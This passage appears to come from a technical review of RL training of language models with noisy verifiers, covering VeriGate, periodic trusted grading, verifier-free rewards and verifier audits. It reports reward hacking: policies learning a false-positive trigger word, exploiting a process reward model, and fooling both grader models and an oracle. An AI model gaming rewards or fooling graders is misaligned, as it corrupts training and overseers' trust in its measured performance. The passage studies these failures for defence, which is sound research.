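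*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* points out that a label can influence training only if the policy produces rollouts that match it. A wrong reference that the policy never gives should therefore make a problem useless for training without teaching the policy anything false. But when Zhu and Kang replaced every reference with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, the policy became 6.7 to 27.8 points worse than before training. Perhaps occasional chance matches did the damage, since a lone accepted rollout gets a very large advantage and these data contained hardly any other signal.

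### Consulting a PRM only when every rollout fails

Correcting the rewards can't help when the answer checker rejects every answer in a group, which is common on hard problems. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got no reward on 45.6% of MATH problems before training and on 39.9% after one pass through the data. On a harder collection, the figures were 82.9% and 78.2%.

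Their method uses the answer checker alone whenever it accepts some rollouts in a group and rejects others. If it rejects all of them, a PRM scores the steps. Each step is credited with its own score plus the scores of all later steps, and the method then compares these sums across the group. If a rollout's three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the sums are 1.9, 1.0 and 0.2. If a second rollout's steps score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, its sums are 1.3, 0.4 and 0.1. The six sums have a mean of 0.82 and a standard deviation of 0.65, which gives these advantages:

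| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rollout | +1.68 | +0.28 | −0.95 |
| Second rollout | +0.75 | −0.64 | −1.11 |

The opening steps score equally well, but the first rollout's opening step gets more credit because a better second step follows it. If the checker failed to parse a correct solution in one of the rollouts, the PRM can still give that rollout credit.

When scores run from 0 to 1, early steps have more terms to add up, a side effect of the sums that Agrawal and colleagues don't discuss. If every step in both rollouts scored 1, the sums would be 3, 2 and 1, and the update would discourage the final step despite its perfect score. Adding another step with a decent score also raises the sums of all the steps before it, which could encourage padding. The researchers prove that a policy gains nothing by raising all the sums for a problem equally, but padding one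 rollout raises only that rollout's sums.

They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model in several ways. The table averages its published scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Source of reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Answer checker alone, GRPO | 24.8 |
| Answer checker alone, Dr. GRPO | 26.6 |
| PRM always, one score per solution | 10.0 |
| PRM only when all rollouts fail, one score per solution | 26.7 |
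| PRM always, credit by step | 21.7 |
| PRM only when all rollouts fail, credit by step (VeriGate) | 27.8 |

With the PRM as the only reward, this model's score on GSM8K fell to 31%, compared with 71% under GRPO. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the same choice lowered the score by only about a point on average. Restricting the PRM to failed groups matters far more than how it assigns credit, since the restriction alone raises the simple version from 10.0 to 26.7.

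VeriGate raises the average score by 3.0 points over the answer checker for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger. The 20% improvement in the paper's abstract makes this advantage look larger because it averages relative gains, including an 84% gain on one small competition set. Dr. GRPO achieves more than half of the smaller model's gain without a process reward model.

The restriction also makes training depend on the PRM for the problems it scores least accurately. Agrawal and colleagues show that its scores match correctness fairly well on MATH-500, but that many correct solutions score low on the hardest collection. When they trained only on hard problems, the policy rewarded by the PRM alone averaged 0.51 on that PRM's scale and 0.03 on a second PRM's, a clear sign of reward hacking. VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14. Both policies got under 2% of the answers right, so VeriGate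 reduced the hacking but didn't solve more of these problems. Cleaner step labels would help, since any bias in the PRM directly affects the updates for failed groups.

*Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* addresses the same failed groups by introducing more diversity among the responses.

### How often a trusted grader has to step in

None of these methods removes the most damaging errors: false positives that a policy can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has tested either correction against such errors. Egashira and colleagues tried the most direct remedy, replacing the faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals.

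When the planted error had caused a plateau, using the perfect verifier on every tenth step was mostly enough to reduce the plateau to a delay. With the word "python", which had caused a collapse, sparse use only slowed the collapse a little, and preventing it required the perfect verifier on every second step. Each step has 256 rollouts, so a full run of 500 steps needs 12,800 trusted verdicts if the perfect verifier is used every tenth step and 64,000 if it is used every second step. A program could supply these verdicts for sums of decimals, but if people had to grade proofs, most developers could not obtain even the smaller number.

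The policies usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted everything, so the training steps that used it had no effect, and the policies learned only from the steps that used the perfect verifier. Most of the computation in such a run is wasted.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests a better way to use a trusted grader. When "python" earned a false reward only 80% of the time, the policy no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% it didn't exploit the trigger at all. Sending a random half of the rollouts in every group to the trusted grader would have the same effect on a trigger, and would take as much grading as using it on every second step. Egashira and colleagues varied the planted error rather than the grading, so this is untested.

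### Rewards without a verifier

Some methods drop the verifier and keep only the reference answer. In VeriFree, the method of *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025), the policy writes its reasoning, and the program then inserts the reference answer in place of the policy's own. The reward is the probability that the policy gives to this answer after its reasoning:

$$R = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$$

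where $x$ is the problem, $z$ the reasoning and $y^*$ the reference answer. If the policy would answer 14 with a probability of 0.9 after a sound derivation, the reward is 0.9. An exact comparison would give 1 in 90% of attempts and 0 in the rest, which has the same average but more scatter. The update also trains the policy to write the reference answer itself, most strongly after reasoning that already makes it likely.

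No model judges the answer, so there is no judge for an empty response to fool. But the two methods are equivalent only if there is a single correct way to write the answer. Suppose the reference is the interval (−∞, −5). After sound reasoning, the policy might write k < −5 with probability 0.75, the interval with probability 0.2, and something wrong with probability 0.05. It would be right 95% of the time, but its reward would be only 0.2, the probability of the interval. After worse reasoning, it might write the interval with probability 0.4 and a wrong answer otherwise, and its reward would be twice as high. String comparison produces the same kind of false negative. Gupta and Joshi report that adding equivalent answers to the reference helped only slightly.

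Long answers add a further problem because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so twenty tokens at 0.9 each give 0.12. RLPR, a related method, uses the average instead, which stays at 0.9. Gupta and Joshi report that on general questions, RLPR's reward ranked a correct response above a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for a rule and 69% for a model verifier.

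An average can hide a low probability on a decisive word, however. Suppose a rate falls in a ten-token reference answer but rises in the policy's reasoning. The policy might then give nine of the reference tokens a probability of 0.95 and the word "falls" only 0.05. The product of these probabilities is 0.03 but their average is 0.86, so the average would reward a wrong conclusion. Gupta and Joshi also cite evidence that rewards of this type still give correct paraphrases too little credit. A wrong reference does at least as much harm as before, since the reward is highest where the policy already gives the wrong answer a high probability.

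### What to measure

Each remedy suits a particular kind of error, so a developer has to know which errors the verifier makes on the outputs of the policy being trained. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates on those outputs at the start and end of training, and reporting an oracle reward alongside the training reward.

A verifier's error rates can be estimated from a sample. Suppose that late in training a verifier accepts 900 of 1,000 rollouts. A trusted grader checks 200 of the accepted ones and finds 20 wrong, then checks all 100 rejected ones and finds 30 correct. At that rate, about 90 of the 900 accepted solutions are wrong, as are 70 of the rejected ones. The false positive rate is therefore about 90/160, or 56%, even though precision is 90%. The false negative rate is about 30/840, or 4%.

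El Mansouri and colleagues calculate that 747 correct and 747 wrong solutions are enough to estimate $J$ to within about 0.11 with 95% confidence. Their bound is conservative, but it suggests that an audit of a few dozen rollouts can detect little more than a collapse.

The trusted grader can also be fooled, so people should read some of its verdicts, particularly late in training. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies trained against reasoning models learned to fool both those models and the stronger model that served as the oracle.

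*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids the shortage of true rewards by building a task in which a program can check both a decision and the reasons given for it. The paper compares this exact verifier with seven deliberately weakened ones. One that checked only the decision was no better than chance at ranking a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one. Another, which lacked one current rule, gave the wrong decision in 10% of 124,416 possible cases. Developers can use tasks like this to learn how a type of verifier fails before they rely on it where no exact check exists.

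Audits of the training task can still miss damage to performance on other tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of Cai and colleagues' experiments, training with uncorrected errors lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-C, a set of multiple-choice science questions, from 73.9 to 43.9.
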